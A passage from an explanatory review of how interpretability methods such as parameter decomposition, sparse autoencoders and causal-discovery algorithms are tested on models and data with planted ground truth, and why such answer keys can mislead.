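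Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. A small network learns to predict each subcomponent's importance g for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r drawn evenly from 0 to 1

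and requires the output to stay the same. An essential subcomponent has g = 1 and always stays on, while one with g = 0 may take any strength. A penalty on g pushes as many subcomponents as possible towards zero.

The random strengths keep SPD from overlooking parts that cancel each other. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes them together would treat both as unimportant. With random masks, one might run at full strength and the other at half, which shifts the output by 1.5, so SPD has to treat both as important.

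### Toy networks and their expected answers

The simplest test network, the toy model of superposition, squeezes its input through a few dimensions and rebuilds it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In one version, five features pass through two dimensions, and the columns of W point to the corners of a pentagon. The expected answer has one component per feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each component has rank one, and together they add up to W exactly. An input with one active feature needs only one component, because the ReLU blocks the interference with the other outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, cannot find this answer because it returns at most two components for this W.

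Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix, which passes the hidden vector on unchanged. Nearly every input uses all of this matrix, so it counts as a single mechanism. However many pieces SPD is allowed, it should split the matrix into one rank-one piece per dimension, so two pieces in two dimensions and ten in ten. Any choice of axes for the pieces is correct.

The table shows how well the methods recovered W. The first number in each cell is the average cosine between a true column and its best match, and the second is the ratio of their lengths.

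| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

APD found the right directions but made the components about 7–11% too short. SPD nearly removed this error and also found the right number of pieces for the identity matrix. The scores alone do not prove that a method separated the features, because they compare each column of W with the same column of the best component and ignore the rest of that component. A single APD component equal to W would score a perfect 1 on both scores. The published weight plots show that this did not happen for the pentagon, where each component contains one column.

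The other toy networks have to compute more functions than they have neurons, a task Braun and colleagues called compressed computation. They receive 100 features with values between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should return x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection supplies x, so the 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLU functions. An obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution and used several neurons for each feature, so Braun and colleagues expected 100 components, one for each function. In a second version, the 50 neurons are spread over two layers, and each expected component spans both.

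APD found components for all 100 functions in the one-layer network. Switching off the components for the active features changed the output a lot, while switching off half of the others usually changed it only slightly. But some components also helped compute the function for a second feature, and this happened more often in the two-layer network. SPD split the input weights of both networks into 100 subcomponents that closely matched the original weights for each feature. It also handled a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions. In the two-layer network, its subcomponents were slightly too strong, which the researchers could not explain. The results for two and three layers also depended on the random starting point.

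The two methods decomposed the output weights of the one-layer network differently. APD split them into about 100 components, one per feature, while SPD found a single mechanism of rank 50 that is active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, but they favoured SPD's, partly because it reproduced the original computations more cleanly. They attributed APD's result to a poor choice for the number of active components. They may be right, but an answer chosen after seeing a method's output cannot test that method. SPD also returned roughly one subcomponent per feature when the researchers raised the penalty on importance, though reconstruction got worse, so the result depends on how much error the experimenter will accept.

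### The dispute over compressed computation

The main evidence for 100 mechanisms was the trained network's low loss. Ignoring a feature adds 1/6 to the loss on average when that feature is active, so a network that computes half the features perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network's loss was lower, at about 0.06. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, 2025) traced this advantage to a side effect of the residual connection.

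The network represents its 100 features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection leaks a little of each active feature into every other output. The neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling this leakage as well as by computing ReLUs. Their real target is

ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M cancels the leakage. Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of M and found that the network's advantage grew with it, up to a point, and vanished without it. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual connection only made training easier. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing matrix and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above.

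The extra task lowers the loss because it makes some directions less important to reproduce. Suppose one feature is active and the neurons respond only to positive values. For a positive input, the layer should multiply x by I + M, where I is the identity matrix, but 50 neurons can reproduce at most 50 of the 100 independent directions. Without leakage, every direction needs a gain of 1, so leaving out 50 loses half of the target. With leakage, the required gains range from about 0.3 to 1.5, and the network can leave out the 50 directions with the smallest gains. At best, this lowers the loss from 0.083 to about 0.064, even with the leakage that remains for negative inputs (author's calculation).

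That is close to the trained network's loss. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the 50 largest eigenvalues. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built from the mixing matrix also beat the obvious solution, though by less than the trained one did. The old answer is therefore doubtful, but they did not fully work out the trained network's mechanism, so nobody has a complete replacement. The doubt probably extends to the two- and three-layer networks, which have the same task and the same kind of residual connection.

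The decompositions of the input weights may still be correct. An input that contains only feature 7 uses only the weights that read feature 7, whatever the network does with the result. A good method should therefore split the input weights into 100 parts even if the network does not compute 100 separate functions. The close match is evidence that APD and SPD found which weights each input uses, but not that each part computes its own ReLU.

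### How a trained network can have a wrong answer key

The designer of a compiled transformer writes the mechanism into the weights, but Braun and colleagues chose only an architecture, a task and a loss, and obtained the weights by training. They could read every weight, but they had to infer the mechanism from the network's behaviour. They correctly observed that the network beat the obvious solution and treated all the features alike, but their inference failed because the loss also rewarded something they had not meant to include. They had some doubts themselves, and gave the task a new name because its solutions seemed to depend less on input sparsity than computation in superposition should.

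*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) tests SPD on a toy transformer with a similar kind of ground truth. A special token appears at a random place in a list and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance. Christensen and Smith argue that a model with two layers of one attention head each can do this in only one way. The first layer marks the token that follows the special one, and the second layer finds that mark and copies the token. SPD recovered both steps, with one subcomponent in each attention matrix except the last, which needed 11 to carry the identity of the copied token.

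An intervention on the original model supports the first step. When the researchers withheld position information from the token to be copied, its attention to the preceding special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The decomposed model's first-layer attention still differed noticeably from the original's, perhaps at positions that do not affect the answer. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

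Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the disputed network in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on both APD and the critique by Bhagat and colleagues. Removing the residual connection was not enough, because the network then learned only half the features, so they also replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, one error of 0.5 adds as much to the loss as 25 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 625, so leaving out a feature raises the loss much more than computing all of them slightly wrong.

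The new network computes all 100 functions about equally well. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. They then rebuilt the network from its connection pattern and three numbers: one weight for connected neurons, one for the others, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with about 28 times for the obvious solution. The best network they built from a new connection pattern did equally well, so an experimenter can construct this mechanism by hand. The variation among individual weights is still partly unexplained.

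Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, provide independent evidence that the choice of loss matters. They trained 400 small networks and measured the interference between features under the best linear readout. Interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum with squared error and almost exactly at the minimum with fourth-power error. Random directions also reach that minimum, so the fourth-power result is not evidence of a special arrangement. But the squared-error result shows that this loss can produce networks from which some features are very hard to read.

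As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had not yet run their planned tests of APD and SPD on the repaired network. They would first need to decide what counts as a correct split of the output weights. Splitting them by neuron gives 50 parts, of which an input with one active feature uses five to seven. Splitting them by output gives 100 parts, of which the same input uses only one if small leaks into other outputs don't count as errors. Both splits add up to the output weights, so the experimenter has to set the permitted error before running either method.

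### Language models and targeted recovery

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, also searches during training for the most damaging combination of removals, which random masks seldom hit. Another new term penalises subcomponents that are active often. The researchers motivate it with a hand-designed network in which 64 circuits, only one of them active at a time, fall into eight groups of eight. Each group could merge into one rank-one subcomponent without increasing the number of active subcomponents, so the older penalty would not keep its circuits separate. The new penalty for each use of a subcomponent is roughly the base-2 logarithm of how often that subcomponent is active. A merged subcomponent is active eight times as often, so its penalty per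 use is about 3 higher.

VPD found 9,972 working subcomponents in the language model, with an average of 205 active at each position. Nobody knows the right decomposition of this model, so Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the active subcomponents reproduced its predictions. Using only those subcomponents raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When they searched for the most damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 with a 20-step search and 25 with a 160-step search. They argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, and they say good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a correct decomposition.

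*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that a chosen set of inputs uses and puts the rest of each matrix into one leftover component. It still begins with toy networks, including the disputed one. Targeting three of that network's 100 features returned exactly three parts for the input weights, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. This result holds up fairly well despite the dispute, because the test only checks which weights the three features use. On the pentagon network with the identity matrix, targeting one feature recovered only the part of the identity matrix that the feature uses, while targeting three recovered the whole matrix, so the correct answer depends on the target.

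For language models, the researchers checked consistency instead. They decomposed the four-layer model on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", first separately and then together. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. Different random starts also gave similar results. Consistency does not establish correctness, since a method can produce the same error twice. A further experiment tested the mechanism more directly. In a 12-layer model, the researchers swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, although training had not optimised the decomposition for such swaps. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

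Vigouroux and Sharkey planted redundant mechanisms in a small transformer by training it to copy a number while randomly switching off one of its two attention layers. Each layer therefore learned to do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents because the penalty on active parts favours leaving out a mechanism whenever a duplicate can replace it.

They looked for the same failure in language models by comparing the effect of removing a subcomponent from the full model with the effect of removing it when only the recovered parts were running. If the removal does little harm in the first case but clear harm in the second, the leftover component probably contains a duplicate of the subcomponent. They found no clear sign of this for the numpy and pandas prompts. A decomposition of the four-layer model on CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages,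 showed some signs of missing duplicates. Someone who used that decomposition to erase an ability could leave a working copy behind.

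## What failure and success on planted models imply for real models

How much a test on a planted model tells researchers about ordinary networks depends on why the method failed or succeeded.

### The argument from failure

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their synthetic SAE benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are directions that add together, and in the benchmark this is exactly true. They argue that an SAE design that fails there has little hope on a real language model. The argument has two premises:

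1. The planted model is easier than a real one in every respect that matters.
2. The cause of the failure is also present in real models.

If both premises hold, the method should fail on real models too. Taken literally, the first premise would be enough, but nobody can check every respect, so in practice the argument depends heavily on the second. Failure is also a matter of degree. The best SAE on the benchmark had an F1 of about 0.88, which may be good enough for some uses. The premises support the conclusion that an SAE will do no better on a real model than on the benchmark.

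The first premise is false if the benchmark is harder than a real model in some way, as the 100-dimensional benchmark of Korznikov and colleagues probably is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is less crowded, but it may still be more crowded than a real model. The cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, and they estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need about a billion features to be equally crowded. Interference also depends on how many features are active at once. In the benchmark, 34 active features in 768 dimensions interfere about as much as 102 would in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions (author's calculation). If Gemma has fewer than 102 features active at once, the benchmark is harder in this respect.

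A benchmark can also be odd without being harder overall. The very small gradients of transformers trained with SIIT are an example.

The second premise is easiest to defend when the cause lies in the method. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one concept implies another, and ordinary text contains many such pairs. When the cause lies in the planted model, researchers have to look for it in a real one. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Because all features share the limited dimensions of the residual stream, two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection. Such weights do nothing useful, but they make it difficult to read a circuit from the weights.

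The same research group had already found interference weights in a toy model, where a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the trained circuit. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. Interference weights could explain this, but the observation does not confirm that they do. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer language model in which they could study individual interference weights.

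### A procedure for finding the cause

An experimenter can narrow down the cause of a failure with seven checks. The examples are for SAEs.

1. **Check identifiability and solvability.** If several answers fit everything the method observes, or the signal is below the information-theoretic threshold, blame the task. If the signal is only below the computational threshold, blame the difficulty of the benchmark.
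2. **Run an oracle baseline.** Supply the true dictionary and let a slow, reliable algorithm find the codes. If it also does badly, the benchmark is too hard. Score the complete planted answer as well. If it does not get the top score, blame the metric. Spurious correlation removal failed this check.
3. **Measure a supervised ceiling.** Train a detector of the same form as the SAE's encoder, but give it the correct labels. If it does well, the information is accessible to such an encoder, and the fault probably lies in how the SAE learns. If it does badly although the oracle did well, the encoder is too simple.
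4. **Start the method at the true answer.** If training moves the directions far away, blame the objective. If they stay, the true answer is at least a local optimum.
5. **Compare the objective at the true and found answers.** Use new data, because the found answer may have overfitted. If the true answer has the lower loss, blame the optimiser, which failed to find it. If it has the higher loss, blame the objective. If the two losses are equal, the objective cannot tell the answers apart.
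6. **Vary the difficulty.** Change the number of dimensions, active features and training examples one at a time. If a modest change towards realistic values removes the failure, blame the benchmark's settings. If the failure persists even in easy settings, it says more about the method.
7. **Run a null control.** Score random directions, or run the method on data with nothing planted. If the null scores about as well as the method, either the method found nothing or the metric cannot detect what it found. The score of the planted answer from step 2 shows which.

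Steps 4 and 5 separate an objective's faults from an optimiser's, as two earlier examples show. In the hedging example the objective is at fault, because a unit that mixes two correlated features has a lower error than one that points along the true direction. An SAE that starts at the true direction will therefore move away from it, and a better optimiser would only reach the wrong answer faster. In the example from Tang and colleagues, training stops even though the true answer has a lower loss, so the fault is the optimiser's.

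Step 4 can give a false alarm if the encoder starts untrained, because its errors will move even a perfect dictionary away from the correct solution. The experimenter should first train the encoder with the true dictionary frozen, then train both. A dictionary that stays in place can also be misleading, since a very low learning rate would keep any dictionary where it started.

The cause of the SAE failures on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is partly understood. The benchmark is solvable in principle and supervised probes do well on it, so neither the task nor the form of the encoder explains the low scores on common features. Hedging suggests that the objective is the cause. Initializing each of an SAE's 4,096 units at a different true direction would test this.

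### A failure in causal discovery

Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer from data which variables cause which, also test their methods on planted answers. They draw a random graph with arrows from causes to effects, simulate data from it, and check whether an algorithm recovers the arrows. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) re-examined several algorithms that had done very well on such tests. The best known, NOTEARS, looks for a graph without cycles that minimises the squared error in predicting each variable from its causes. GOLEM is similar but maximises a likelihood.

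The simulations had 10 to 50 variables and 1,000 samples. NOTEARS performed excellently on the raw data but far worse after Reisach and colleagues standardised it, rescaling every variable to have a variance of 1. The diagnostic procedure helps explain why.

The task accounts for part of this failure. If the noise is Gaussian and its size in each variable is unknown, no method can distinguish A → B from B → A. It can only find the class of graphs that fit equally well. But NOTEARS and GOLEM did not recover this class either, and the results were similar for other kinds of noise, for which the whole graph is identifiable in theory.

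Comparing the objective at the true and false answers reveals a second cause. For two variables, the squared error of the graph X → Y is

Var(X) + Var(Y | X)

Nothing predicts X, so all of its variance counts as error. Suppose B = 1.5A + noise, where A and the noise each have a variance of 1. The table shows the error for each direction of the arrow (author's calculation).

| Data | A → B (true) | B → A (false) |
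|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.00 | 3.56 |
| A in units ten times smaller | 101 | 34.0 |
| Standardised | 1.31 | 1.31 |

On the raw data, the true graph has the smaller error. Changing the units of A gives the false graph the smaller error, although the causal relationship is the same. After standardising, the errors are equal, so for two variables NOTEARS fails because of its objective, and a better optimiser would not help. For larger graphs, finding out whether the objective or the optimiser is at fault would require comparing the error of the true graph with that of the graph NOTEARS returned.

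Why GOLEM fails is less clear. One version allows each variable to have a different amount of noise, and its objective should favour the correct class of graphs given enough data and a well-chosen penalty on extra arrows. That version's failure therefore suggests a problem with the optimiser or the penalties. Starting the optimiser from the solution of a simpler version did not help, but starting it from the true graph would be a more informative test.

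This version of GOLEM also did better on standardised data than on raw data, even though standardising only removes information. Reisach and colleagues trace this to GOLEM's first training steps, which on raw data tend to favour arrows towards low-variance variables. In these simulations, those arrows usually point the wrong way. Data that make a problem easier in theory can make it harder for a particular algorithm, so the first premise of the argument from failure needs checking for each method.

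### When success comes from a leak

NOTEARS did so well on the raw data because the variances in the simulated data indicated the causal order. An effect inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variances tend to grow from cause to effect. In a chain of four variables with weights of 1.5 and noise variances of 1, the variances are 1, 3.25, 8.3 and 19.7 (author's calculation).

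Reisach and colleagues measure this leak with varsortability, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with more variance than the one they started from. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is chance level. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations. On raw data, a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and uses ordinary sparse regression to predict each one from those before it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. In a real data set on signalling between proteins, varsortability was only 0.57, and the algorithms' consistent advantage disappeared.

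Standardising sets every variance to 1, which removes this clue, but in the chain of four the correlations between neighbours still grow in the direction of the arrows, from 0.83 to 0.94 to 0.97 (author's calculation). Reisach and colleagues showed that a simple rule based on such correlations can be used to infer the direction of a chain better than chance.

Planted networks can leak the answer in similar ways, through unusually large weights or the traces of narrow fine-tuning. An experimenter who suspects a leak can build a baseline that uses only the suspected clue, such as a ranking of components by weight size. A method deserves credit only for improving on that baseline. A single baseline is rarely enough, because removing one clue may leave another.

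Unrecorded choices in preparing data can have the same effect. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, describe public MRI data sets whose undocumented processing had made the problem artificially easy. A model developed on such data performed 47% worse on newly collected scans. They recommend that researchers state how they constructed a ground truth and in what context it is reliable.

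Success on a suitable planted model is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. If the planted model has passed the diagnostic checks and the method still can't find a mechanism in it, there is little reason to believe the method's answers on a harder model. But a method that succeeds may have relied on a clue or a simplification that is absent from real models.

### The blame problem

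An explanation can also disagree with the planted answer because the model never learned that answer. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) discusses this for methods that score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. The blame problem is not knowing whether a poor result is due to the explanation or to the model it explains.

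In a synthetic data set, the features labelled as relevant may not be the ones a trained network uses. In one benchmark, the designers chose which features matter for each cluster of data. They declared the horizontal coordinate irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network used it to separate that cluster from its neighbour, so an accurate explanation of the network would have lost points. The image classifier that relied only on objects at the edge and the toy network whose hundred "mechanisms" later came into doubt raise the same problem.

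One remedy is to test methods on a model that people can already interpret. In logistic regression, each feature contributes its weight times its value to the log-odds of a prediction, so the correct explanation can be read from the model. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most reasonable kind of test because it avoids the blame problem. But success on logistic regression does not show that a method can explain a neural network.

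Another remedy is to measure importance by intervening on the trained model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about how the data arose from the truth about what the model uses. They define the importance of an input part S_j as

g_j = f(x) − f(x without S_j)

In artificial pictures of birds, researchers can remove the wings cleanly and record how the model's prediction changes. The result correctly describes the model even if the model relies on the wrong cue. But if the wings and the beak are each enough to identify the bird, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. As in circuit discovery, redundancy can distort ground truth based on single interventions.

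The choice of metric can also change which explanation scores best. Akhavan Rahnama illustrates this with an example in which rank correlation supposedly disagrees with distance and cosine similarity, but the published numbers favour the same explanation on all three measures. The point is still correct. If the true importances are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the explanation (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) has the right order but is at a distance of 0.49, while (0.5, 0.24, 0.26) swaps the last two features but is only 0.08 away (distances calculated for this report).

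### Evidence that results transfer

The best evidence for a planted benchmark would be that its scores predict scores on real models. There is some evidence of this kind for SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns from language models that also appear on their benchmark. Two are the contrasting strengths of Matryoshka SAEs and matching pursuit SAEs. The other three are that supervised probes outperform SAE units, that JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs nearly tie, and that letting more units fire raises recall and lowers precision.

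This agreement is encouraging but does not show that the benchmark resembles a language model in detail. All five patterns were already known, and the benchmark includes hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had linked them to SAE faults. Matryoshka SAEs generally had the best feature quality, and matching pursuit the best reconstruction, across the correlations, firing rates and hierarchy depths the researchers tried, so the agreement cannot show which of those settings is realistic. The agreement also depends on how the SAEs are trained, since Matryoshka SAEs came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark.

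Checking a new prediction would be a stronger test. For example, researchers could measure whether matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations better in language models with fewer dimensions, as they did on the benchmark.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs rather than the assumption that features are linear directions. Their experiment shows that SAEs would have problems even if the assumption were true, but it cannot establish that the assumption holds in language models, where the SAEs could be flawed and the assumption also false. They acknowledge that nobody knows realistic values for the number of features or the strength of their correlations, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in planted models.

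In the benchmark, doubling a feature's strength gives more of the same feature, but there is some evidence against assuming this of real models. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, and they may push activations outside their normal range. The results show that a network can respond to a direction in very non-linear ways, but not that it stores its own features like this.

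### What the neuron findings cover

Which planted models are realistic depends on how real networks store features, and work from late 2026 has reopened that question. Many researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable after all. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

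Cammarata also reinterprets the image model InceptionV1, an early source of evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that gradually started responding to related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

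Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) explains that such counts can differ because researchers may require a unit to fire on a coherent set of inputs, have a short description or play a single causal role, and the same unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

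A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs but have the same effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions could still pass this test.

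*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart passages on similar subjects. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

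inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the first of these tests to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a short description, an explanation that lists hundreds of thousands of them is not short. This study did not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

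All these findings are about the hidden neurons of the MLPs, so they do not show that the residual stream is free of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Neurons can also have mixed meanings without superposition. For example, two features that point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but each activates both neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this and other such cases.

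If the neuron findings hold up, a realistic planted transformer would have mostly single-purpose neurons in its MLPs and overlapping directions in its residual stream. Toy networks in which each neuron serves 10 to 12 unrelated features would then be poor models of real MLPs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE benchmark is less affected because its 768 dimensions match the residual stream of Pythia 160M, whose activation sizes it imitates. Planted circuits may also need more redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but many InterpBench circuits have one or two components.

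Individual neurons can also serve as a baseline. A method that learns new features for an MLP should recover a planted mechanism better than a list of the MLP's neurons does. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is some evidence that this baseline is useful for audits. As with other audits of this kind, an experimenter would need to check how much of the success came from traces of narrow fine-tuning.

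### Can known answers settle the matter?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped build InterpBench, has debated with another researcher, Furman, how much such tests can achieve. Furman argued that interpretability has no equivalent of the public benchmarks that quickly expose bad ideas elsewhere in machine learning. Methods such as saliency maps and SAEs attracted great enthusiasm before later work found serious problems with them. Researchers should therefore ask before publishing how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

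Garriga-Alonso asked why the field does not simply require methods to recover known answers, as Jonas and Kording had proposed for neuroscience. Researchers would then only have to build one sufficiently realistic model instead of anticipating every source of error. This was the idea behind InterpBench, and Garriga-Alonso still thinks a better version could drive progress.

Furman agreed that this is a good direction but replied that every such benchmark faces a dilemma. If researchers train the model realistically, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they can't be sure the result is realistic. Raising a score on InterpBench therefore can't replace careful scientific method the way raising a score on an ordinary capability test sometimes can.

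The experiments so far support Furman on the dilemma. The compressed-computation network came from ordinary training and had a doubtful answer key, while SIIT gives a more reliable key but produces unusual gradients. But the dilemma is not absolute, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the repaired version of that network normally and could still rebuild it from a simple description with little extra loss. Rebuilding a network this way is strong evidence for an answer key, but so far it is practical only for very small networks.

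Garriga-Alonso's proposal depends on knowing when a model is realistic enough, and there is no agreed measure of that. Researchers can rely less on any one model by testing a method on several kinds. Compiling weights, SIIT training and fine-tuning each distort a network differently, so a method that does well on all three is less likely to succeed because of one of those distortions.
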